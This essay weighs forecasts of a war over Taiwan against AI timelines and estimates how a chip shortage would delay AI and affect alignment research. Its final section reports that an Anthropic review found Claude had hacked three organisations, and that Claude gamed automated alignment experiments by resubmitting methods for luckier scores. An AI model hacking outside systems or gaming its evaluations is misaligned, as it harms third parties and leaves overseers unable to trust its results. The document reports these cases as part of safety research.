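Forecasts from 2023 cited by 80,000 Hours suggest that a war between the United States and China is much less likely than a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan. They gave a 17 per cent chance of a US–China war before 2035, or about 1.6 per cent a year, and a 68 per cent chance that a conflict between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people by 2050, or about 4.3 per cent a year. Even if every US–China war began over Taiwan, these rates imply that most such Taiwan conflicts would not lead to a US–China war.

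In *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?*, von Sydow (2024) reviewed forecasts made between 2013 and 2023. Many experts thought China was likely to use some kind of force against Taiwan within ten years, yet forecasters rated the overall risk of war as low. Both can be right, because the force could be a blockade rather than an invasion.

The choice of event greatly affects the result of the formula. The table uses rounded hazard rates based on the forecasts above.

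| Event | Yearly hazard | First if AI's median wait is 3 years | 10 years | 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large great-power war | 1% | 4% | 13% | 26% |
| Any great-power war | 2% | 8% | 22% | 41% |
| Invasion of Taiwan | 5% | 18% | 42% | 63% |
| Blockade of Taiwan | 12% | 34% | 63% | 81% |

The last two rows are least reliable for long waits for transformative AI, because they are based on the assumption that today's tension over Taiwan will continue for decades. The Metaculus figures behind them also date from 2025. Even so, the smaller events would probably still be the most likely to come before transformative AI, and they would probably delay it least.

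### When transformative AI might arrive

Few forecasters are asked about transformative AI as such, but Metaculus has two well-known questions on general AI. In July 2026, its forecasters expected the first "weakly general" system in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The weaker system must do well at tests such as conversation, a mathematics exam and an old video game. The stronger one must also be able to assemble a model car. A system could pass all of these tests and still be too expensive or unreliable to do most of the world's work, and a system could transform the economy without being able to assemble the car.

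The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect a much longer wait. In a survey in April and May 2026, the median expert forecast that AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, and the median superforecaster said 2047. This is a more demanding standard than transformative AI, which only has to do most valuable work.

These dates assume such AI arrives before 2100, which the panel thought about 80 per cent likely. The chance of it arriving by 2050 is therefore only about 40 per cent (half of 80). That implies a hazard rate of about 2.1 per cent a year, which would make a great-power war almost as likely as AI to come first. However, the institute itself has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

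The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, has expected faster progress than the panel. According to a comment under *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, its model predicted an "automated coder" in 2031 and superintelligence in 2034 when run with the median settings of Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland. An automated coder is an AI that could do all of an AI company's programming. It would probably speed up research, but programming is a small part of the economy, and the same system might be unable to run a hospital or negotiate a contract.

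Counting from late 2026, the automated coder in that forecast is about five years away and superintelligence about eight. With a 2 per cent hazard rate for war, there is a 13 per cent chance that war comes before the coder and a 19 per cent chance that it comes before superintelligence. Transformative AI would probably arrive between the two, so using the coder's date understates the chance that war comes first.

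If general AI arrives in about six years, as Metaculus forecasts, the chance of a great-power war coming first is 15 per cent. AI forecasts differ so much that they affect this figure more than the dispute over whether great-power war has become rarer. The chance is 8 per cent if AI is 3 years away and 41 per cent if it is 24 years away, so a reader who gives the two equal weight would put it at about one in four.

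### Forecasts that leave war out

AI Impacts, a research group, has run several of the largest surveys of AI researchers. In its 2023 survey, the combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. But AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption, so the estimate does not account for the possibility of a great-power war.

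Such a date is the right one to use in the formula because it assumes no war. It is misleading only when people quote it as a prediction of what will happen. Suppose the median wait without war is 24 years and the hazard rate for war is 2 per cent a year. The chance that transformative AI arrives within 24 years and before any war is about 41 per cent, not 50. If a war caused little delay, AI might still arrive within the 24 years despite one, which would close some of the nine-point gap. With a median wait of three years, the chance that AI arrives within that time and before any war is 49 per cent, so leaving out war makes little difference.

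*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* found the same gap in forecasts that set no such condition. The AI Futures Project's overall forecasts did not mention a possible conflict. In its scenario *AI 2027*, China considers invading or blockading Taiwan only because the United States has more computing power. In another scenario that the essay criticises, China waits until 2034 to impose a blockade, and only because of American cyberattacks on its AI projects.

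According to the essay, China could easily attack Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI before either government takes advanced AI seriously. China has been building special barges for landing troops and practising landings with civilian ferries. Its leaders may think they have only a few years before slower growth and an ageing population weaken the country relative to the United States. Xi is in his seventies and would probably like to take Taiwan in his lifetime.

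A war over Taiwan that is about AI is unlikely until AI is nearly good enough to frighten a rival, but a war over territory could happen in any year, including one in which transformative AI is still far away. Only a war over territory could therefore cause a long delay by coming early. The essay accepts that forecasters may leave such shocks out of their models, but argues that they should do so openly and, ideally, estimate how likely the shocks are. The objections to the essay do not weaken this modest recommendation.

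The main objection is to the essay's dates for AI. The essay originally said that the *AI 2027* forecasters now expected AI to take off in the 2030s, which made a war over Taiwan look likely to come first. Kokotajlo replied that this was misleading and posted a graph of his and Lifland's forecasts. The essay now attributes the later dates to only some of the forecasters, and says that people who are confident that we will be well on the way to superintelligence before 2030 should give its argument less weight.

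Shorter timelines make an invasion much less likely to come first. If the yearly chance of invasion is 5 per cent, cutting the median wait for transformative AI from eight years to three lowers the chance that an invasion comes first from about 37 per cent to 18 per cent. But another commenter doubted that the correction mattered for an invasion in early 2027. Even Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts implied at most a 27 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2028, so an invasion that early would still probably come before it.

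That defence works only if the war comes early. If ICDS is right that China is unlikely to attack before about 2029 or 2030, AI developers will have several more years to build transformative AI before a war. The essay's point is weaker for people who expect both a later war and earlier AI, but it remains strong for anyone who doesn't expect transformative AI until well into the 2030s.

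## How far a war would slow AI development

A war that starts before transformative AI arrives gives alignment researchers more time only if it slows AI development. A full nuclear exchange might delay it for decades or centuries. After a blockade, an invasion of Taiwan or a long conventional war, industrial society would still be working, and AI developers would mainly be short of chips. The delay would then depend on how much of the world's chip production the war stopped and how quickly factories elsewhere could replace it.

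### How companies make an AI chip

Production has five main steps. A designer such as Nvidia plans the circuits with specialised software. A chip factory prints them on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. A packaging plant joins the processor and the memory so closely that they work as one unit. Contract manufacturers then build the finished chips into servers.

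*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists typical suppliers for AI servers. TSMC makes the processor and packages it with a technique called CoWoS. SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron supplies the memory, and companies such as Hon Hai and Wistron assemble the servers. The finished servers may still stand idle if the data centre is short of network switches, power equipment or cooling.

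Taiwan would be hardest to replace in printing and packaging chips. According to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (April 2026), nearly all of the world's leading-edge wafer production and chip packaging takes place in TSMC's Taiwanese plants. A column on the website of Astrid, an Italian policy foundation, notes that even chips printed in the United States have to go to Taiwan for packaging. Packaging capacity is also tight. *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race* (Hart, 2026) reports that Nvidia alone holds about 60 per cent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. A new factory in Arizona therefore does little for AI in wartime unless a packaging plant outside Taiwan can finish its chips.

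The supply of memory chips depends mostly on South Korea, where two of the three main producers are based. A war that spread there could stop AI chip production even if TSMC's factories survived.

Taiwan's engineers may be harder to replace than its buildings. TSMC had about 73,000 employees when Yadav and Reason studied how Taiwan might protect its chip industry in an invasion. That is too many to evacuate, but a much smaller number may have skills that nobody else has. They thought Japan and South Korea were the most practical refuges.

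Whether Taiwan's engineers escaped would affect the delay everywhere, because those who reached Japan could help its factories expand. But Yadav and Reason thought an evacuation was unlikely, because moving the engineers out early would reduce Taiwan's output just when it needed money for the war, and a quick Chinese victory would leave no time to evacuate them.

They also doubted that Taiwan would blow up its own factories. They thought it more plausible that someone would disable the equipment, for example by contaminating the mirrors in a lithography machine or altering the masks that carry the circuit patterns. Individual engineers could do this without orders. This sabotage would leave the buildings standing, so production could resume sooner than after bombing if Taiwan won and its engineers were still there.

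### Factories outside Taiwan

TSMC's Arizona site, announced in 2020, is the most important alternative. Its first factory began mass production at the end of 2024. According to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, it is now making more chips of the 4-nanometre generation and contributing to profits. The second factory should start receiving equipment in late 2026 and the third in September 2027.

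Hart puts TSMC's planned investment in Arizona at $265 billion, for ten chip factories and two packaging plants. Only the first of the ten factories is in production. In January, MForum.ru's *TSMC планирует построить 12 фабов в Аризоне* (2026) reported that the first packaging plant would not reach mass production until 2028.

DonanımHaber's *TSMC, ABD’deki 165 milyar dolarlık yatırımını büyütecek* reports that TSMC executives consider the company's first Arizona factory comparable to its most advanced Taiwanese ones in efficiency and technology. This is good evidence that people can make advanced chips efficiently outside Taiwan. But TSMC will keep developing its newest processes in Taiwan, close to its research teams, which have helped the Arizona factory. The factory is also easy to disrupt. In the third quarter of 2025, a power failure at a gas supplier stopped production for a few hours.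 TSMC had to scrap several thousand wafers, and the site's quarterly profit fell by 99 per cent.

Japan is a weaker alternative. TSMC has fallen behind in building its second factory at Kumamoto because orders were weaker than expected, and it has slowed its plan to equip the factory for 2-nanometre chips. South Korea has Samsung, which makes leading-edge processors as well as memory. In the United States, Intel is trying to make more chips for other companies. Neither Samsung nor Intel has TSMC's scale, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected neither to have free capacity when a war began.

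Chip buyers have been slow to protect themselves against a war over Taiwan. The heads of Nvidia, Apple and AMD were "shocked" in 2023 to hear how soon an invasion could disrupt their supplies, according to Wccftech's *Big Tech Now Sees Relying Solely on Taiwan For Their Chip Needs*. They then pressed TSMC to build factories outside Taiwan. Yet TechSpot reports that for years the large American technology companies mostly left their supply chains where they were.

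Older factories could ease the shortage. Yadav and Reason estimated that training a leading AI model on older chips would multiply the total cost by less than 10 to 20. A training run that costs $1 billion on the newest chips might then cost $10 billion or more, which a large state could afford but few companies could. According to Hart, China's main chipmaker, SMIC, is one to two generations behind TSMC, so Chinese developers might train on older chips. But this would require far more chips and electricity for the same result, and older factories also have other customers.

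It isn't clear whether the United States or China would lose more. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, the LessWrong essay discussed earlier, points out that China also depends on Taiwan for much of its computing power. The United States would almost certainly stop selling chips to China during a war and crack down on smuggling, and it would still have Intel and the chip factories in Arizona. But China's own factories would be hard to stop without bombing them.

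### Stock and flow

A war over Taiwan would cut the supply of new AI chips but leave most of the installed stock in place, so developers could go on training and running AI systems. They would lose the growth they had been counting on, which would be a large loss because the installed stock has been growing very fast.

A simple example with invented numbers shows how long the loss might last. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power is 1 and would normally reach 3 in a year, which means additions of 2. Taiwan supplies 90 per cent of the additions and stops. The other factories supply the remaining 0.2 in the first year and double their output every year after that. The stock then grows as follows:

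| Time after the war starts | Added during the year | Stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 years | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 years | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 4 years | 1.6 | 4.0 |

The stock passes 3 after about 3.4 years, so the war causes a delay of about 2.4 years. This result is sensitive to the assumptions. Each row of the next table changes one assumption and keeps the others the same.

| Assumption | Years until the stock reaches 3 | Delay in years |
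|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Taiwan supplies 70% of additions | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Other factories raise output by 50% a year | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Other factories deliver nothing in the first year because they cannot package chips | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| A fifth of the stock wears out each year | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| A blockade stops Taiwan's output for only six months | 1.5 | 0.5 |

AI chips typically last only a few years, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes, so a long war would shrink the stock of chips as well as stop its growth. Developers could slow this decline by keeping chips that they would have replaced with more efficient ones in peacetime.

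The delay also depends on how much computing power developers need. If they needed only 1.5 times the starting stock, which they would normally have after three months, the war would delay them by about 1.5 years. If they needed 9 times the starting stock, which they would have after two years if the stock kept tripling each year, the delay would be about 3.3 years.

### Better algorithms on old chips

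Progress in AI also comes from better algorithms, which let developers do more with the same chips. *AI 2027* attributes about half of past progress to algorithms and half to more computing power. Researchers in California and Beijing could still work on algorithms during a war in Taiwan.

Suppose that better algorithms double what each chip can achieve every year, and that what matters is effective compute, the stock of chips multiplied by this efficiency. In peacetime, effective compute would grow sixfold in a year, because the stock would triple and efficiency would double. With the wartime stock in the example, the same growth would take about 1.9 years, so the delay falls from 2.4 years to 0.9.

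This is probably too optimistic, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the shortage halved the pace of algorithmic progress, so that efficiency doubled only every two years, the delay would be about 1.8 years. But the shortage might lead researchers to work harder on efficiency, since they could no longer solve problems by buying more hardware.

A government could also concentrate the existing chips in one project. Suppose the leading developer has 40 per cent of the stock in the example, or 0.4. In peacetime its holding would triple to 1.2 in a year. If the government gave it every AI chip when the war began, it would have 1 immediately and 1.2 after a year, so the war would not have delayed it by that point. It would later fall behind its peacetime growth, because a government can pool the stock only once. Everyone else would also lose access to AI services, which would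 be politically difficult and would hurt an economy that had come to depend on them. No government is likely to transfer every chip, but a partial transfer could remove much of the delay for the leading project.

### Why published estimates differ

Published estimates of the damage differ widely. The LessWrong essay on Taiwan cites a report estimating that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a discussion, published in 2022 by the China and technology podcaster Jordan Schneider, that predicted world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. An expert quoted by Tom's Hardware warned that a single well-placed missile could make new iPhones unavailable for three years.

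Much of the gap arises because these estimates measure different things. A rival firm can match TSMC's technology long before it has enough factories to match TSMC's output, so 20 months could be right for matching the technology but far too short for replacing the supply. The 15-year prediction covers all microprocessors. It assumes that the world loses Taiwan's engineers and specialist suppliers along with its factories, and that Samsung and Intel also struggle because they need Taiwanese materials.

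The supply of AI chips would probably recover sooner than the supply of chips in general. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's gross margin at 70 to 75 per cent, so AI companies could pay much more than makers of cars or washing machines for the remaining chipmaking capacity. A shortage lasting 15 years for the whole economy might therefore last only a few years for AI, unless governments reserved that capacity for weapons or essential goods.

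The 15-year prediction is also out of date. A commenter under the LessWrong essay expected less of a slowdown than forecasters did in 2022, because the Arizona factory is now running and the United States has begun to address other weak points in the supply chain. But the factory's history also suggests that 20 months is too short. TSMC took about four years to go from announcing the factory to mass production, in peacetime and with experienced Taiwanese staff. A wartime government could skip permits and pay for round-the-clock construction, but it could not quickly train the engineers or make ASML produce lithography machines much faster.

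If a war destroyed Taiwan's chip factories in the next year or two, it would most plausibly set back the supply of AI computing power by about two to five years. This estimate is a judgement based mainly on how long new factories have taken to build. AI itself would probably be delayed less, because algorithms would keep improving.

Detailed models of the delay are rare. An amateur simulation from 2025, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, starts from the figures in *AI 2027* and assumes that an invasion destroys Taiwan's industry in November 2026. American AI companies then add computing power 12 to 18 times more slowly. In one version, progress is proportional to computing power, and the leading American company needs a fixed total number of calculations to reach highly capable AI. It gets there 33 months after May 2025, compared with 30 in the original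 scenario.

The delay is only three months because the company's computing power has already grown about sixfold by the time of the invasion, so it can do the remaining calculations on the chips it has. In the simulation, China's leading developer reaches the same total at about the same time, so the United States loses its lead because of the war. The three months are not a reliable forecast, because the simulation takes its very short timelines from *AI 2027* and leaves out any wider economic damage, which its author admits could slow the American company further.

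### The war with Iran

A war in 2026 tested some other parts of the supply chain. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February, and most shipping stopped through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas. In early April, shortly after a fragile ceasefire, Epoch AI examined what would happen to AI if the strait stayed closed for many more months.

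Gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70 per cent. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea each get 30 to 40 per cent of their electricity from gas, but chip factories earn enough that they could easily pay higher power prices. TSMC's electricity cost about $3 billion in 2024, less than 3 per cent of its revenue. Epoch AI estimated that power prices would have to rise more than tenfold to threaten production.

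The closure also cut off about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use to cool wafers. South Korea claimed to have enough to last until June, and experts expected chipmakers to outbid other users, though moving the gas might be difficult. Epoch AI was less certain about helium than about electricity, but did not expect a shortage to stop production of AI chips.

Existing data centres were also fairly safe from high energy prices. The electricity for one Nvidia H100, an AI chip, costs about $1,000 a year at American prices, while its owner can rent it out for more than $15,000. Planned data centres in Europe and Asia were more vulnerable, because a 10 to 20 per cent rise in total costs could get some of them cancelled. The United States has most of the AI data centres and produces more gas than it uses, so it was largely unaffected.

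Epoch AI concluded that the war would not matter greatly for AI unless it escalated dramatically. This shows that high prices alone are unlikely to stop an industry with such large profits. It applies much less to a war over Taiwan, where fuel might not arrive at any price. Taiwan imports 97 per cent of its gas and stores enough for about 11 days, according to AllMind AI, a site that summarises financial news. A complete blockade could therefore force the government to ration electricity within weeks, even if nobody fired at a factory. Epoch AI expected chip factories to be among the last to lose power, but they would still run short of imported chemicals, gases and spare parts.

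### Attacks on data centres and power

Iran also struck Oracle and Amazon data centres in the Gulf states, and Amazon's customers lost some services. These were not AI data centres, but Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a very large AI data centre under construction for OpenAI. In Epoch AI's view, the Gulf was never likely to host more than about a tenth of the world's AI data centres, so losing them would not reduce the global total by much.

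The attacks matter more as a precedent, because a war between the United States and China could reach the main stock of chips, which stayed intact in the example above. Suppose that attacks destroyed half of that stock on the first day and that the factories outside Taiwan survived. The stock would then start at 0.5 and reach 3 after about 3.7 years instead of 3.4. The added delay is only about four months because most of the chips in the final stock come from later production. Attacks on the remaining factories would do far more lasting harm.

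The LessWrong essay suggests that China might use cyberattacks to disable American chip factories and that the United States would probably retaliate against Chinese ones. If both succeeded, perhaps nobody could make advanced chips, and the United States would benefit because it already has more of them. Attackers could also shut down data centres by disabling the power grid, either through hacking or with the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. Operators could restart many undamaged computers once power returned, but replacing damaged transformers could take much longer.

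Katzke and Futerman argue that China might also attack this infrastructure to stop the United States from gaining a decisive advantage in AI. Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, pointed out in 2026 that Chinese missiles could easily destroy Taiwan's chip factories without an invasion. It therefore recommends keeping China dependent on TSMC too, so that destroying the factories would hurt China.

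Similar attacks occur in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about an international AI race. In about a third of the recent games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), computing power was the main reason for China's actions toward Taiwan, and the Chinese army seized TSMC's factories, which set Western AI companies back significantly. In some games China restarted the factories and gained computing power. This is doubtful in reality because the factories depend heavily on foreign suppliers, as Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, also told Fortune (2023).

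### Money and people

A great-power war could also cut investment in AI. Insurance Journal (2026) published an estimate that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would reduce China's economic output by 11 per cent and that of the United States by 6.6 per cent in the first year. It also warned of a crash in share prices, which depend increasingly on hopes for AI.

The war with Iran threatened investment too, because the Gulf states had reportedly planned up to $300 billion of AI investments, funded largely by oil and gas revenue. Epoch AI considered this probably the most important direct effect of that war on AI. But the Gulf states supply tens of billions of dollars a year, while total spending on AI equipment and buildings may soon exceed $1 trillion. American technology companies provide most of that total, and their profits would fall in a war over Taiwan.

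The delays from losing investment and losing chips would overlap, so the total delay would be shorter than the two added together. A company that cannot find chips to buy has less use for money. Lost investment would do the most damage later, if companies could not afford to build replacement factories or to fill data centres once chips were available again. Governments might then pay instead, as they often do in wartime.

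A war could slow research by sending scientists to fight. The British physicist Henry Moseley, who had recently explained the order of the chemical elements, was killed at Gallipoli in 1915 at the age of 27. Governments in the Second World War were more careful and moved many scientists into military research. They would probably treat AI researchers the same way today, so a war would be more likely to change what researchers worked on than to send them to the front. Foreign researchers would be more at risk of losing their jobs, since a government at war with China might not let Chinese citizens work on secret projects, however useful they were.

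### Whether war speeds up technology

Some people expect military spending to outweigh all this damage. Traders in a small play-money market, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, gave an 18 per cent chance that the boost from military research would be larger than the harm to chip supplies. One commenter thought a war would probably be too short for research to make up for the loss of chips. So few people traded that the price is only a rough sign of opinion, and earlier wars are better evidence.

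During the Second World War, the US government's Office of Scientific Research and Development paid universities and companies to work on military problems such as radar. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), the economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat used records of the inventions the office funded to compare places and fields that received more of this money with those that received less. The places that received more went on to produce more patents and gain more high-technology businesses and jobs. These effects lasted until at least the 1970s.

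This is strong evidence that wartime money can speed up the technologies it goes to, but weaker evidence that war speeds up technology as a whole, because scientists who worked on radar could not work on other things. Much of the benefit also came after the war, in a country whose factories and universities had not been bombed.

The economic historian Alexander Field, however, argued in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022) that the war reduced productivity in American manufacturing, meaning how much factories produced from a given amount of labour and equipment. Companies had to switch suddenly to goods they had never made, and shortages of materials repeatedly interrupted their work. They became much better at making bombers and ships, but the country needed few of either after 1945, and what the companies had learned did not help much in making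 ordinary goods.

The two accounts are compatible, since a few favoured technologies can advance quickly while the rest of the economy becomes less efficient. AI needs both research and manufacturing. A government could speed up research by paying for it, as governments did with radar. But chip production depends on thousands of specialised suppliers working without interruption, and Field's account suggests that war is especially bad for that kind of industry.

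In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted how much computing power people could buy for $1,000 throughout the twentieth century and argued that it had grown smoothly through both world wars and the Great Depression. If he is right, a future war might hardly affect the trend.

His chart cannot show this, because its scale is too coarse. Suppose that computing power doubles every two years and a war stops progress for five. Computers would then be about six times less powerful than they would have been without the war. On a chart that covers a trillionfold increase, with each tenfold step the same height, that gap takes up only about 6 per cent of the height. A reader could easily miss it among the ordinary differences between machines, yet a five-year delay would matter a great deal to alignment researchers. The chart also shows only the price of computing on selected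 machines, so it would not show whether a war had left the best design unchanged but drastically reduced the number of machines that anyone could make.

The Second World War helped computing in some countries. British engineers built the Colossus machines to break German codes, and the American army paid for ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to calculate the paths of shells. In Germany, however, an air raid on Berlin destroyed Konrad Zuse's pioneering Z3 computer. Colossus used electronic valves and telephone equipment that British factories already made, but a government that wanted a leading AI system today would need chips that its own factories probably couldn't produce. Speeding up AI during a war would therefore be harder than the example of the 1940s suggests.

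### What a wartime government would fund

Governments at war usually want results before the war ends. Much of the money for AI would therefore go to uses that could help within months, such as guiding drones, finding targets in satellite images, planning supplies and defending computer networks. A commenter under the LessWrong essay on Taiwan expected AI to let drones recognise and attack targets without a human steering them. A small model on a cheap chip could do much of this. Such work would bring transformative AI only slightly closer and would take engineers away from general research.

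Military users would also want large general models for analysing intelligence, writing software and attacking enemy networks. These uses overlap much more with the development of transformative AI. But running the models for thousands of officers would take up chips that developers could otherwise use for training, and nobody could easily buy more. A wartime government might therefore deploy AI faster but develop more capable systems more slowly.

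How much a government invests in a technology during a war can depend heavily on when leaders expect it to be ready, as the history of the atomic bomb shows. In 1942, German officials concluded that a bomb would probably come too late to affect the war, and they kept their nuclear research small. That same year, the American government greatly expanded its own project, partly because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. It spent about $2 billion and had a bomb within three years.

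Leaders who expected a war to last two years would have little reason to start a large government AI project if they thought transformative AI was ten years away. They would have much more reason if they thought it was only a year or two away. At that point, developers might already have most of the chips they needed, and a government could give one project many more by taking them from everyone else. War is therefore most likely to speed up AI development when transformative AI is already close, which is also when a chip shortage would slow it least. A war over Taiwan that began when transformative AI was ten years away would be much more likely to cause a net delay, probably of a few years.

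## Whether the extra time would make AI safer

A war over Taiwan could plausibly delay AI by a few years. Those years would make AI safer only if researchers used them to get better at aligning it. They need advanced models to study, chips, trained colleagues, money and access to each other's results to do that, and a war could take away some or all of these.

### What alignment researchers need

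Extra time is more useful when researchers have capable models to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023 because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compared using them to study alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, both about how to build AI well and about what goes wrong when developers build it badly.

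Anthropic's investigation of its own models is an example of safety research that required models capable of hacking. In July 2026 the company reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic found no single cause, but biased reasoning had become less common in its production models over time, and it suspected that newer training methods were responsible for the decline. Its checks before release had not revealed such severe misalignment, so it added tests for this behaviour.

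A war fought mainly around Taiwan would leave the existing models running, so this kind of research could continue. But researchers would wait longer for new models, and some doubt that lessons from today's models will apply to systems far more capable than people. If they are right, a delay ten years before transformative AI would help much less than one just before it.

Alignment research also relies partly on AI now. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). For each fault, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the research literature, proposed ways to retrain a small model, tried them and shared the results. The experimenters barred them from copying answers from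 a stronger model and rejected any method that significantly damaged the small model's general abilities.

The best methods reduced all ten faults and also worked on tests that Claude had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic, which took part in the research, reports that on deception the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. Methods proposed by six experienced human researchers closed 20 per cent on average. The comparison favours Claude, because the humans had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas, while Claude's best method was the best of roughly 150.

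A company that could not buy new chips could still do this research, because it needs few of them. Each attempt took about half an hour on one chip, so a single chip could have run all 1,601 attempts in just over a month. Using Claude cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher.

Harder problems would need more computing power. Chen and colleagues warn that some faults may appear only when AI agents work for days at a time, so researchers would need many long runs to study them. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability. Claude also cheated in 2.4 per cent of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a luckier score, and their approach works only for faults that somebody already knows how to measure. A chip shortage would therefore do the most harm to research on the faults that people understand least.

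In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic asked whether AI could speed up alignment research as it already speeds up AI development. In an encouraging early result from the August experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 took about 60 hours to improve the alignment of an unfinished version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The improved version closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. If each generation of models can help align the next, a delay is more useful when it leaves the current generation intact.

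Losing human researchers would still matter, because somebody has to decide what to test and whether to believe the results. But the 28 experienced researchers in the August experiment had worked on AI safety for only 2.5 years on average, so if a government drafted many such people, the rest could probably train replacements within a few years.

AI companies could run short of money sooner. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. No company could expect to raise that much after a war crashed the stock market. A company short of money might cut alignment research before work that customers pay for.

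Wartime secrecy would hurt automated research as well as human research. When Chen and colleagues stopped Claude from reviewing the literature on sycophancy first, the share of the gap it closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. When they stopped the five copies of Claude from reading each other's results, the share fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. They tried each change only once, so these figures are suggestive at best. But 98 per cent of Claude's methods for sycophancy built on one published technique, which is further evidence that Claude relies on open publication.

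### Delay by war and delay by choice

In a deliberate pause, developers stop making AI more capable but keep making it safer. The pauses of 2026 were small. In September, OpenAI halted the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. In November, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Neither company stopped its other AI research.

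Amodei hopes for much more. He believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend it on alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists how he would use the time: running AI companies more carefully, aligning models with human values, studying what happens inside them and testing them for longer. He has a reason to want this time soon, because the research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, researchers have about half as long to study each level of capability.

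In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build AI first. Lifland disagreed in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, because people are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. A war could in principle provide enough time if Amodei is right about how much is needed. On Lifland's view, even a five-year delay might be too short, though it could still lower the risk.

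How much a war would help also depends on how far it disrupted alignment research. Suppose the war delays transformative AI by D years, and for T years researchers work at a fraction f of their peacetime pace. Compared with peace, they gain D years of work from the delay and lose (1 − f)T years to the disruption, for a net gain of D − (1 − f)T years.

If a war delayed advanced AI by two years and disrupted safety research for four, researchers would get more done before that AI arrived than in peacetime only if they kept working at more than half their normal pace during the disruption. At a quarter of their normal pace, they would lose one year's work. A deliberate two-year pause would give them two extra years of work at their normal pace, or four if companies also moved staff and chips from capability to safety and doubled the pace.

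People can also choose when to start and end a deliberate pause, for example by ending it once they have fixed a serious fault, but they can't time a war this way. However, a wartime chip shortage would slow many developers whether they agreed to it or not, whereas a company that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals.

### Overhang

Some of the time gained during a chip shortage could be lost afterwards, because algorithms that improved during the shortage would create an overhang. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that effective compute grows sixfold a year in peacetime, because the stock of chips triples and better algorithms double what each chip can do. A war then freezes the stock for four years while algorithms keep improving at the same pace. When the factories reopen, developers who have waited years for chips buy enough within two years to bring the stock to where four years of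 peace would have put it. The new chips run the improved algorithms from the first day.

| Years after the war starts | Effective compute in peacetime | Effective compute with the war |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1,296 | 16 |
| 6 | 46,656 | 5,184 |

Developers are about 2.5 years behind when the shortage ends and about 1.2 years behind two years later. In those two years they go from 16 to 5,184, which would have taken about 3.2 years in peacetime. If dangerous systems first appear in that range, researchers have more time before those systems exist but less time to study them.

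The history of neural networks gives this idea some support. Researchers had developed the basic methods by the 1990s but lacked the computers to use them on a large scale. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a large network on graphics chips and entered it in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. Its error rate was about 15 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent for the next best entry. Better hardware can therefore suddenly make old methods much more effective, though in this case researchers also needed new data and some new methods.

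Evidence also suggests that developers keep improving algorithms when chips are scarce. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules, and the model still competed with leading American ones. But this example doesn't show whether developers would keep improving algorithms if a war left them with no chips at all.

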